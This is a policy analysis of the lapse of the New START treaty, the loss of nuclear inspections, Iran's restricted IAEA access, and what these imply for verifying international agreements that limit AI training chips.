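Neither country is now legally bound to limit its long-range nuclear weapons. Lewis and Stein mention Gottemoeller's reminder that there was an earlier gap in treaty limits on these weapons, after the first agreement expired and the Senate never ratified its successor. The Federation of American Scientists is therefore not quite right that this is the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap. Lewis and Stein more carefully say that this is the first time since either the early 1970s or the 1980s that the two countries have had no bilateral arms limits, depending on whether the treaty limiting missile defences counts.

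The right to inspect also ended in February 2026, though no inspector had travelled since March 2020. While New START was in force, Putin could have readmitted American inspectors by ending Russia's suspension, under rules both sides already knew. To resume inspections after the expiry, the two governments would need a new agreement on where inspectors could go, what they could see and what legal protection they would have.

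The bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and other national technical means (NTM), and on hiding weapons from them, also lapsed. New START no longer forbids either country to dazzle a satellite with a laser as it passes over a missile base, or to put a roof over silos while crews work on the missiles. A country that scraps a bomber no longer has to leave the pieces in view for 60 days.

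Even without these bans, each side has reason not to blind the other's satellites, because it depends on its own and would have to expect retaliation. Some experts have suggested that the two governments make a political promise not to interfere, which would probably not need the Senate's approval. Such a promise would require little of either country and reveal nothing about its weapons, so it looks like one of the easier parts of the treaty to replace.

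The treaty's expiry made the American countermeasures of 2023 pointless, since Russia no longer had a treaty to comply with. It did not affect the 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches or the 1989 agreement on nuclear exercises, which were separate from New START.

### Whether either side has added weapons

Both countries have many more warheads than they deploy. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile in February, about 1,770 of them deployed. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many warheads each country could add to its existing forces.

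| | United States | Time needed by the United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Several years, if it also refills 50 empty silos | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | Many months | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks | Hundreds |

In theory, American submarines could take 800 to 900 more warheads. The federation uses the lower figure because a submarine with full missiles could not fire one carrying only one or two warheads if the president wanted a limited strike. On missiles alone, the United States could add roughly 800 to 900 warheads and Russia 600 to 700, a difference that helps explain Putin's offer.

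The United States has prepared to use this capacity but has not announced that it will. In February the Air Force command in charge of land-based missiles and bombers said it could put several warheads on its Minuteman III missiles and make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President", according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. On 3 March the command test-launched an unarmed Minuteman III with two re-entry vehicles, as Air Force Materiel Command (2026) reported. The test showed that the missile can still carry more than one warhead, although each of the 400 deployed missiles carries only one.

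If the government chose to restore the bombers, Congress required work to begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and to finish by the end of 2029, according to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*. The deadline for starting passed on 7 March 2026 without any public announcement that work had begun. That month Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, still counted 280 submarine launch tubes, or 20 on each boat, the same as under the treaty, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026).

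Russian officials have not claimed otherwise. In July, Gatilov said Washington had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads and convert aircraft but had not officially announced any increase, according to *Гатилов* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. In late September there was still no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

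This is good evidence about launchers but weak evidence about warheads. Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing new silos or rebuilt bombers, but they could not tell whether an American submarine had left port with six warheads on each missile instead of four. Lewis and Stein thought some submarines might well go out with heavier loads, and that neither the public nor the Russians would know.

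As far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, both countries did roughly what Putin had proposed in the months after February, without promising each other anything. A promise would have made it somewhat politically harder to exceed the limits, but it would not have helped either side find out whether the other had exceeded them.

### How much the loss matters

The day after the treaty expired, the Peace Research Institute Oslo published *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, in which Baev (2026) argues that little of value was lost. Baev reasons that a treaty depends on the will to observe it, which Russia had shown it lacked by suspending New START. He adds that the limits never constrained Russia's modernisation programme, which had just produced its eighth Borei-class missile submarine. They also did not cover many of the weapons that most worry Europeans, such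 as the Oreshnik intermediate-range missile and the Tu-22M3 bombers that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities, and the treaty did not stop Putin from making nuclear threats.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American critic of New START, calls it the worst arms control treaty since the Reagan administration. It points out that Russia's deployed forces were already under the limits when the treaty took effect in 2011, so only the United States had to make cuts.

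Much of this is true, but it mostly shows that New START was a narrow treaty. Its negotiators did not try to stop Russia from replacing old submarines or threatening its neighbours. The claim that the limits constrained only the United States was out of date by the end. In its last declaration, Russia reported one warhead fewer than the cap, and private analysts think it loaded some missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry to stay below the cap.

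The United States and Russia had each planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the other would stay within the treaty's limits. Without that assurance or any exchange of data, the Federation of American Scientists expects each country to plan for the worst. It warns that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if every missile and bomber carried a full load, but calls a build-up on that scale highly unlikely. It thinks the two countries may load extra warheads on some weapons immediately and make gradual increases elsewhere over the next few years. It also thinks a build-up by the two largest nuclear powers would make it harder to persuade China to accept limits.

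RUSI was mainly concerned that expiry could further weaken the credibility of America's promise to protect Europe with its nuclear weapons. It judged that neither the United States nor Russia could begin a major build-up soon. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, had overrun its budget by 81 per cent, and Russia's Sarmat had failed several tests. Loading stored warheads was more practical, and RUSI added that a long period without rules might let both sides prepare to expand faster later. This assessment is consistent with the American record from February to October, when the government paid for preparations, tested a missile with two re-entry vehicles and announced no new deployments.

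Baev was therefore largely right about the short term. Expiry also took away less than the events of 2020 and 2023 had, because inspections and data sharing had already stopped. The longer-term loss is more serious. A Russian or American leader who wants more warheads no longer has to break or leave a treaty to get them, and a rival who suspects a build-up has no agreed record to check and no commission in which to raise the matter. This matters little while both governments are content with roughly their present forces, but it would matter a great deal if either began loading warheads in a crisis.

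### From February to the Shenzhen summit

For most of 2026 the two governments proposed terms for talks but held none. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said on 3 February that Moscow needed to see "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia before it would discuss strategic stability. Washington proposed talks with several nuclear powers. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that Moscow had offered to extend the limits and Washington had refused to hold talks in the present circumstances (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

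Russia's public tone then became more urgent. On 28 September Peskov said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", because experts would need a long time to work out an agreement. In November Russia and its partners in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of former Soviet states, said they regretted that nobody had taken up Putin's offer, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). The complaint omits that Russia itself had stopped the inspections and data exchanges that would have made the offer easier to accept.

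Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Höller's *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (2026) reports that the American government had surprised many observers by pushing to discuss nuclear reductions there. The full text of the leaders' declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. In one, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the other, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention limits, data or inspections.

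Abdalla (2026) reports in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* that Trump claimed "incredible inroads" but cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its own arsenal. Trump had told Fox News that morning that China was willing to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that this would be more than half of the American stockpile. Trump called the cut "a hard thing" to do. This is his account of the Chinese position, and Beijing has not published any such offer.

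China has long said that it will not enter arms control with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts. Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat this condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This less noticed change may matter more, though it might be a courtesy to guests. China last held formal nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023 and declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

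China also has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. In the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

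No government appears to have proposed new inspections since the treaty expired. The nearest thing to a proposal came from Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military commentator and defence magazine editor, who said on the day of the summit that Russia was ready to negotiate a successor to New START with mutual inspections. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the state outlet Sputnik, reported his remarks. Korotchenko does not speak for the Kremlin, whose September 2025 offer did not include inspections.

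The American demand to include China in a new agreement makes inspections harder to arrange. Russian and American officers spent more than thirty years learning how to host each other's inspectors. China has never joined a treaty that lets foreigners count its nuclear weapons, so a three-way agreement with on-site checks would need inspection procedures for Chinese bases developed from scratch.

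## Whether lost inspection rights can be restored

American and Russian inspectors have lost access to each other's bases twice since they began visiting in 1988. They first lost it when START I expired, and regained it within sixteen months. They lost it again in March 2020 and had not regained it by December 2026, more than six and a half years later. Access can be restored, but the two governments would now have to rebuild far more than they did in 2011, and they have not started.

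### Four breaks, two absences

| Break | Cause | Successor under negotiation? | Data that still flowed | How long it lasted | Did inspectors return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | START I expired | Yes, throughout | Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | 16 months | Yes, in April 2011 |
| 2020 | COVID-19, then Russia's refusal in 2022 | No, only broader talks | Declarations, notifications and launch notices | Almost three years, until the next break | No |
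| 2023 | Russia suspended New START | No | Launch and exercise notices; American notifications until June 2023 | Almost three years, until the next break | No |
| 2026 | New START expired | No | Launch and exercise notices | Ten months so far | No |

The United States and Russia lost on-site inspections in 2020 and have not regained them. They then lost most of the data in 2023 and the legal right to both inspections and data in 2026. Inspections have resumed only after the 2009 break, which was an easy case.

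In 2009 the two governments were already negotiating a successor to START I. In 2020 they held wide-ranging talks but reached no agreement (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*), and they have negotiated nothing since 2022. Talks alone may not bring inspectors back. The governments negotiated in 2009, and reopened their bases to inspectors, because both wanted limits and inspections.

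Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations in December 2026. Kimball expects little from the dialogue on nuclear risks that the leaders promised in Shenzhen. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

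### What a break wears away

Inspections depend on legal rights, a baseline, trained people with the right equipment, and working habits between the two sides. When inspections stop, these are lost at different speeds, and some are much harder to replace than others.

Legal rights to inspect can end overnight, as they did in December 2009 and February 2026, but replacing them is slow. Two years passed between the decision to negotiate New START in April 2009 and the first inspection in April 2011, even though the negotiators could draw on START I's text and inspectors. If talks opened in January 2027 and went at the same pace, inspections would resume in early 2029, nearly nine years after the last one.

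Inspections probably won't be restored soon, since the Kremlin itself expects talks on a replacement treaty to take a long time. The drafting could go quickly, though, because New START's detailed inspection rules still exist on paper. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) quotes one that let inspectors bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

A baseline goes out of date gradually, as forces change. Edward Ifft, a former American arms control negotiator, writes in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) that the data the two sides had to exchange would fill about 100 pages, and that they updated it with about 2,000 notifications a year. At that rate they would have sent almost 6,000 between Russia's suspension and the treaty's expiry, but the only ones sent were from the United States, in the first three months.

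Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that as analysts lose confidence, their narrow estimates widen into "a range of possibilities". Military commanders then ask for more weapons, he said.

The two sides could rebuild a baseline for deployed weapons fairly quickly, because the weapons can still be counted. In 1995 American teams carried out START I's baseline inspections at about 70 former Soviet sites in 120 days. New START covered only 35 sites in Russia. A new declaration and a few months of visits could give the Americans a verified record of the missiles Russia has deployed.

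Inspectors could not recover the history of missile production in the same way. In 2023 Russia stopped announcing when new missiles left the factory, so the Americans would struggle to tell whether it had declared all those it had built since. The count of stored missiles would be the least reliable part of any new baseline.

Inspection skills disappear as people retire or change jobs, and there is little public information about how many trained inspectors either country has kept. New START let each side list up to 300 inspectors, but with at most 18 visits a year and ten people on a team, no more than 180 could have gone in any one year. None has gone since March 2020, so an officer who joined the American inspection force that summer could have served for six years without counting the warheads on a Russian missile.

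Elliott explained that experienced inspectors used to teach the next generation. "That train has been broken now," he said, though he thought the two sides could rebuild it. Gottemoeller wants specialists from bodies such as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency at any new talks, because disputes over technical details are inevitable. The negotiators of 2009 could call on people who had inspected Russian bases that same year, but by 2027 the most recent inspection experience will be seven years old.

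Equipment should be less of a problem, since New START teams used fairly simple tools such as satellite receivers and neutron detectors. The two sides would still have to work out covers and procedures for new weapons, including the Sarmat missile, which Russia test-launched two years after inspections stopped.

Only some of the working habits have survived. The two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers still pass on launch notices, so their staff remain in contact, but the Bilateral Consultative Commission has not met since October 2021. Alexander Yermakov, a research fellow at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, writes that the last sustained and intensive talks on strategic arms probably took place in 2020.

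Elliott stressed that personal relationships "really matter a lot" in this work, but the 1980s suggest that governments can start without them. When American and Soviet negotiators broke off their talks in late 1983, neither country had ever admitted the other's inspectors to its missile sites. The first American inspectors reached Votkinsk in July 1988, less than five years later. Building up people and habits takes time, but two governments that want inspections can evidently do it from nothing.

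### Iran, where the inspectors are ready to return

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, has trained staff and a standing agreement with Iran but still cannot get into the most important sites.

In February 2021 Iran withdrew the extra access it had granted inspectors under a 2015 nuclear deal. Cameras kept recording in the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran withheld the recordings and removed the cameras in June 2022. The International Atomic Energy Agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Inspectors could still count the installed centrifuges and measure the uranium at the declared enrichment plants, but they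 could not work out how many other centrifuges Iran had built and stored elsewhere.

Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 ended the visits to the enrichment plants too. Iran had declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

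Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, is also unaccounted for. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the stock "for a year and a half". Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, further damaged nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

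The agency says it could resume its work at short notice, and the four Western governments say there is no technical obstacle. Iran says it will cooperate when "legal and actual conditions permit", but it refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. In a letter to the agency, Iran also brought up an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. It wanted assurance that nobody would misuse or exploit what the agency learned, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

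Iran's uranium would be harder to account for than Russia's deployed warheads. New START limited what each side had on its missiles at a given moment, so if the limit were revived, an inspector in 2029 could find a Russian missile with too many warheads. In Iran, inspectors need to trace all the uranium. If Iran showed them half of it and said that bombs had buried or destroyed the rest, they would have little evidence to check that claim against. Russia's stored missiles pose a milder version of the same problem.

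### When openness helps an attacker

Iran's stated fear is central to a theory by the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argue that a state must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is not cheating, but that what it reveals may also help the rival attack it.

In their model, one state decides whether to build weapons in secret, and its rival offers it something in return for restraint. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep its promise if

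(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides gain from a deal, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is what the cheat gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side of the formula is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

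A rival has to watch a state more closely if that state could arm faster. If S is 20, G is 50 and k is 2, in arbitrary units, and a secret effort has a 20 per cent chance of success, the rival needs at least a 25 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 40 per cent and nothing else changes, the rival needs at least an 83 per cent chance of detecting it.

The formula sets a minimum for monitoring. If satellites and spies can provide that much, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to admit the rival's inspectors, who may bring home information that makes an attack more likely to succeed. Monitoring therefore also has a maximum, beyond which the rival would do better to attack than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing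 useful to an attacker, the two sides could always find a workable deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Their best example is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sensitive places such as presidential palaces and the security office that guarded Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

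The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides agreed on narrower access. At Votkinsk, the Americans used a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted one's design.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, a threatened government should close the sites where inspectors could learn something useful for an attack and be more willing to keep others open. Iran's behaviour fits this, since it has admitted inspectors to Bushehr but not to the bombed sites. The evidence is not conclusive, because Iran also has the least to hide at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

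Russia's behaviour fits Coe and Vaynman's model only in part. Yermakov calls the duty to report on its bombers "the final straw" in Russia's decision to suspend New START, because Ukraine was striking their bases with apparent American help. This is the kind of danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. But Russia had closed every site to inspectors, including its silo fields, in August 2022, four months before the drone attack on Engels. In 2023 it also stopped sending notifications about missiles in silos, whose positions the Americans already knew. In the model, a state that openly shuts out monitors does so to arm, but Russia did not build up on a large scale after it closed its bases.

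A simpler explanation is that inspections follow political relations. This accounts better for how much Russia closed to inspectors and for its demand that the United States change its policy on Ukraine before it would reopen. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that the design of a deal's checks matters only once both governments are open to a deal, and doubts that they are today.

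Bad relations between Russia and the United States did not alone stop the checks. Inspectors used almost their full quota of visits for six years after Russia seized Crimea, and Russia sent notifications throughout the first year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. Access ended after Russia's leaders decided they could use it to pressure Washington.

The two explanations also overlap, because a government has more to fear from what inspectors see when relations are worse. Leaders' judgment of that danger can change. During the second round of INF talks, from 1985 to 1987, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspectors would have seen much the same things in 1983, when the first round ended, but Mikhail Gorbachev had since come to power. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives such changes more weight.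 It argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network.

The Russian evidence suggests that politics predicts when access will end or resume better than Coe and Vaynman's theory does. The theory is more useful for predicting which sites will be hardest to reopen. Once it wanted to, Russia could probably readmit inspectors to its silo fields at little military risk, but it would have good reason to keep them out of its bomber bases while Ukraine can still attack those bases.

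### Satellite checks with the host's help

Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors could make inspections unnecessary for some agreements. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, Morić and Korda (2025) describe how this might work after New START. Under their proposal, called "cooperative technical means", each side would expose its weapons to the other's satellites at agreed times instead of receiving inspectors.

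The two countries would first recommit to New START's limits, resume declarations and notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would then add remote checks. A count of the warheads on a Russian missile might go like this:

1. The United States chooses a silo and a time when one of its satellites will pass overhead. It tells Russia too late for a crew to change the missile's load.
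2. Russian crews open the silo and uncover the front of the missile.
3. The satellite photographs the exposed re-entry vehicles.
4. American analysts compare the number in the picture with the number Russia has declared for that missile.

Similar checks could show whether a silo or a submarine tube held a missile at all. Between checks, satellites would be used to detect crews loading missiles. Loading an SS-18 takes about 12 hours, according to a report from 2000, so satellites would have to pass over more than once every 12 hours. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in the dark, which makes loading harder to hide.

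Military satellites may have cameras sharp enough to count warheads, but commercial ones probably do not. In 2019 Donald Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, and private analysts used it to work out that American spy satellites could resolve details of about 10 centimetres. The sharpest standard commercial images resolve about 30 centimetres. A re-entry vehicle is roughly half a metre across at its base, so it would be about five pixels wide in a spy satellite's picture and fewer than two in a commercial one. Morić and Korda themselves could not tell from a commercial picture whether five bumps in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or water seals.

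Morić and Korda hope that governments could use commercial satellite images to expose violations without revealing what their own satellites can do. That could work for launchers and bombers, but commercial cameras are not yet sharp enough for warheads. Several companies are developing sharper ones.

Remote checks could make up for some of their weaknesses by being more frequent, since they would disturb a base much less than a visit. If Russia had overloaded 30 of its 300 missiles, ten on-site counts a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. Forty satellite checks would have an 87 per cent chance, even if each spotted an overloaded missile only half the time.

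The calculation assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. If Russia found a reliable way to hide a warhead from above, all forty checks would fail. On-site inspectors are harder to fool because they watch the crew work and search the room for anything the crew has removed.

Satellites also cannot show whether a re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy. Morić and Korda answer that counting re-entry vehicles would still give an upper limit on warheads, which is enough to enforce a cap. They say at one point that the whole system could provide the same degree of transparency as New START, but elsewhere, more convincingly, that it would at first be less likely to detect cheating.

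They also point out that Washington and Moscow observed the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 for years without on-site inspections. But SALT II limited missiles and launchers, which satellites can see. It did not require anyone to count the actual warheads on each missile.

The proposal would keep foreign inspectors off Russian bases, but it would not resolve all of Russia's objections. Russia would have to resume reporting the location of its bombers. Morić and Korda also suggest painting codes on bombers and mobile launchers so that satellites can identify them. This would be cheap and sensible in peacetime, but while Ukraine is attacking Russian bombers and can buy satellite images, the codes would make the targets easier to find. A workable first version would leave out bombers and start with silos, which cannot be moved.

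The scheme is weaker than inspections for monitoring warheads, mobile missiles and submarines at sea. It is more promising as an interim measure until inspections resume. With regular declarations, the baseline would go out of date more slowly, and crews would get used to opening silos at a foreign government's request. The two sides would also need a commission to settle disputes, which would bring their specialists back into regular contact.

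Even this may be too much for Moscow for now, since Putin's offer of September 2025 left out data exchanges as well as inspections. More modest steps are available. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* proposes a stopgap treaty that would only ban interference with satellites in peacetime. Ifft suggests that the two sides exchange some New START data while they negotiate. That would be more useful than a ban on interference, because satellites alone cannot supply the declared warhead loads that the Americans have lacked since 2022.

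None of these measures would give inspectors any practice. Each government could train new inspectors on its own missiles, but this would teach them little about dealing with reluctant hosts. If a bridging arrangement lasted until 2035, anyone who had inspected a foreign missile base under New START would have done so at least fifteen years earlier, and many would have retired.

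## What the break means for agreements on AI

Developers train the most powerful AI models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a small city. Because these chips can be counted, researchers who want governments to agree on limits for AI have studied how the nuclear powers counted missiles. Several propose that the United States and China admit inspectors to the sites that hold the chips. New START's history suggests that such access could end for reasons unrelated to the chips.

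### Strong inspections grew out of weak ones

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. In all three fields, the strongest checks came after weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first inspected only research reactors, then extended its inspections during the 1960s to all the nuclear facilities a country declared. It began looking for secret facilities in the 1990s, after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The Americans and Soviets relied on satellites in 1972, then opened medium-range missile sites to each other under the INF Treaty and long-range ones under START I.

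Baker thought AI could follow the same path. Governments would start with limited checks on chips, get used to inspectors, and tighten the checks when they saw a need. The first agreement should therefore give inspectors flexible powers. After the Iraqi scare, the IAEA could quickly adopt changes that needed only a majority vote, such as new equipment, but changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and fewer countries have accepted them.

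The American-Russian record supports Baker on how strong checks begin. It also shows that governments can later weaken them, as the two countries did after START I. Iran did the same in 2021 when it withdrew the IAEA's extra access. Checks can be removed much faster than they are built up. The Americans and Soviets took 23 years to move from their first satellite-only agreement to START I's inspections, while Russia stopped its declarations and notifications within a week of Putin's speech in February 2023.

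Baker also found that the strongest system in each field had no known major failure, because it had detected every known attempt at a serious violation. Russia's closure of its bases does not count against New START on this measure of detection, because Russia closed them openly, even though inspectors visited during only nine of the treaty's fifteen years. Baker draws cautious conclusions from the American-Russian part of the record, since neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more weapons than the treaties allowed. The evidence suggests that large-scale cheating is risky while inspectors have access, but it gives little indication of how long they will keep that access.

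*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) applies the step-by-step idea to trade. It argues that the United States could develop checks to enforce its limits on chip exports and later reuse them in international agreements. This would give engineers practice and produce working equipment. But the checks would be one-sided, with the seller checking its customers. Monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant was also one-sided by the end, and Russia refused to renew it. China might accept such checks to get American chips but still see no reason to let American inspectors near chips it makes itself.

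### Quarrels about something else

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements. It finds that a two-country agreement can avoid the deadlock common in large bodies that decide by consensus, but may break down over outside events, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An American-Chinese agreement on AI would be vulnerable to such events too. China has already declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

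COVID-19 had already stopped New START inspections when the war in Ukraine began, so Russia only had to refuse to let the inspectors back. An AI agreement would need to withstand a political crisis that begins when its checks are already suspended for a harmless reason.

Adding more countries to an agreement has limited benefits. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia could block updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates arms and technology exports, because the group decides by consensus and cannot expel a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention has stronger rules: a member may not refuse an inspection that another member demands, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop one. Yet when Syria failed to comply, the organisation that oversees the convention could do little more than suspend Syria's rights,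 partly because Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council.

A large organisation can keep operating when two of its members fall out, and its inspectors can stay in practice by working elsewhere. But the IAEA's trained inspectors have not gained access to Iran's bombed sites.

### What the AI proposals rely on

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance without the others. The table lists the layers, with an inference from New START's history about what would happen to each if a government shut out foreign staff and equipment.

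| Layer | How it works | If the host government shuts foreigners out |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep traces of what they have done, for confidential analysis | Chips might keep recording, but nobody could check them for tampering |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The host could disconnect them |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other signs, to show whether the declared work adds up | The host could disconnect them |
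| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Reports could continue, at more risk to the employees |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Interviews would stop |
| National intelligence | Each government gathers its own information | It would continue |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, and this is true technically. A fault in a chip's security, for example, would not stop an employee from reporting a secret project. But the layers are less independent politically, because one government order could weaken or end most of them on the same day. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 had much the same effect.

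The first three layers also need years of engineering, or at least substantial research, before they could withstand a determined government. The other three are closer to ready, though their effectiveness is uncertain. For doubtful findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses, from requesting clarification to temporarily shutting down the chips concerned or imposing a partial penalty. They also say verifiers could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation. New START shows the limits of that rule, since Russia did not reopen any base to inspectors after the United States found it noncompliant in January 2023.

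The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop companies from building AI much more capable than people until they can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, because reliable remote checks do not yet exist. Intelligence agencies, satellites, and electricity and sales records would help find hidden chips.

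The draft also provides for up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. Each needs the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could veto a visit to its own territory or block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, would work better. Washington and Beijing might refuse to sign on those terms, which may be why the draft gives them a veto.

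A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The withdrawal article does not mention a country that stays in the agreement but refuses inspections, as Russia did. Another provision comes closer to covering that case by requiring owners to switch off chips whose use nobody could verify. This would considerably weaken the incentive to refuse inspections. Russia's missiles stayed on duty after it barred inspectors from its bases, whereas a country that barred inspectors from its data centres would lose the use of them if it obeyed the rule. If it disobeyed, satellites might detect the violation, because large data centres give off a great deal of heat.

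The draft backs its switch-off rule by allowing any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the chips. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning about inspections and attacks, this threat could make access harder to obtain, because a government that expected its rivals to bomb its data centres in some circumstances would hesitate to show their inspectors the layout.

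Other papers also rely on visits, at least at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would send inspectors to chip factories too, with cameras and staff interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which covers limits on research rather than chips, lists 28 kinds of check and assigns the visits to inspectors employed by an international authority.

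In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, tested several possible agreements against difficult conditions. The paper made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, according to a summary of the same title on the website of IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the work. That is a sensible starting point, since New START's negotiators wrote its inspection rules for a relationship they expected to stay workable.

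*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a technical analysis, acknowledges that it does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what should follow when one of them detects a violation. It also cautions that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may matter before technical limits do. New START supports this point, since American inspectors could not use its detailed procedure for counting warheads once Russia had closed its bases to them.

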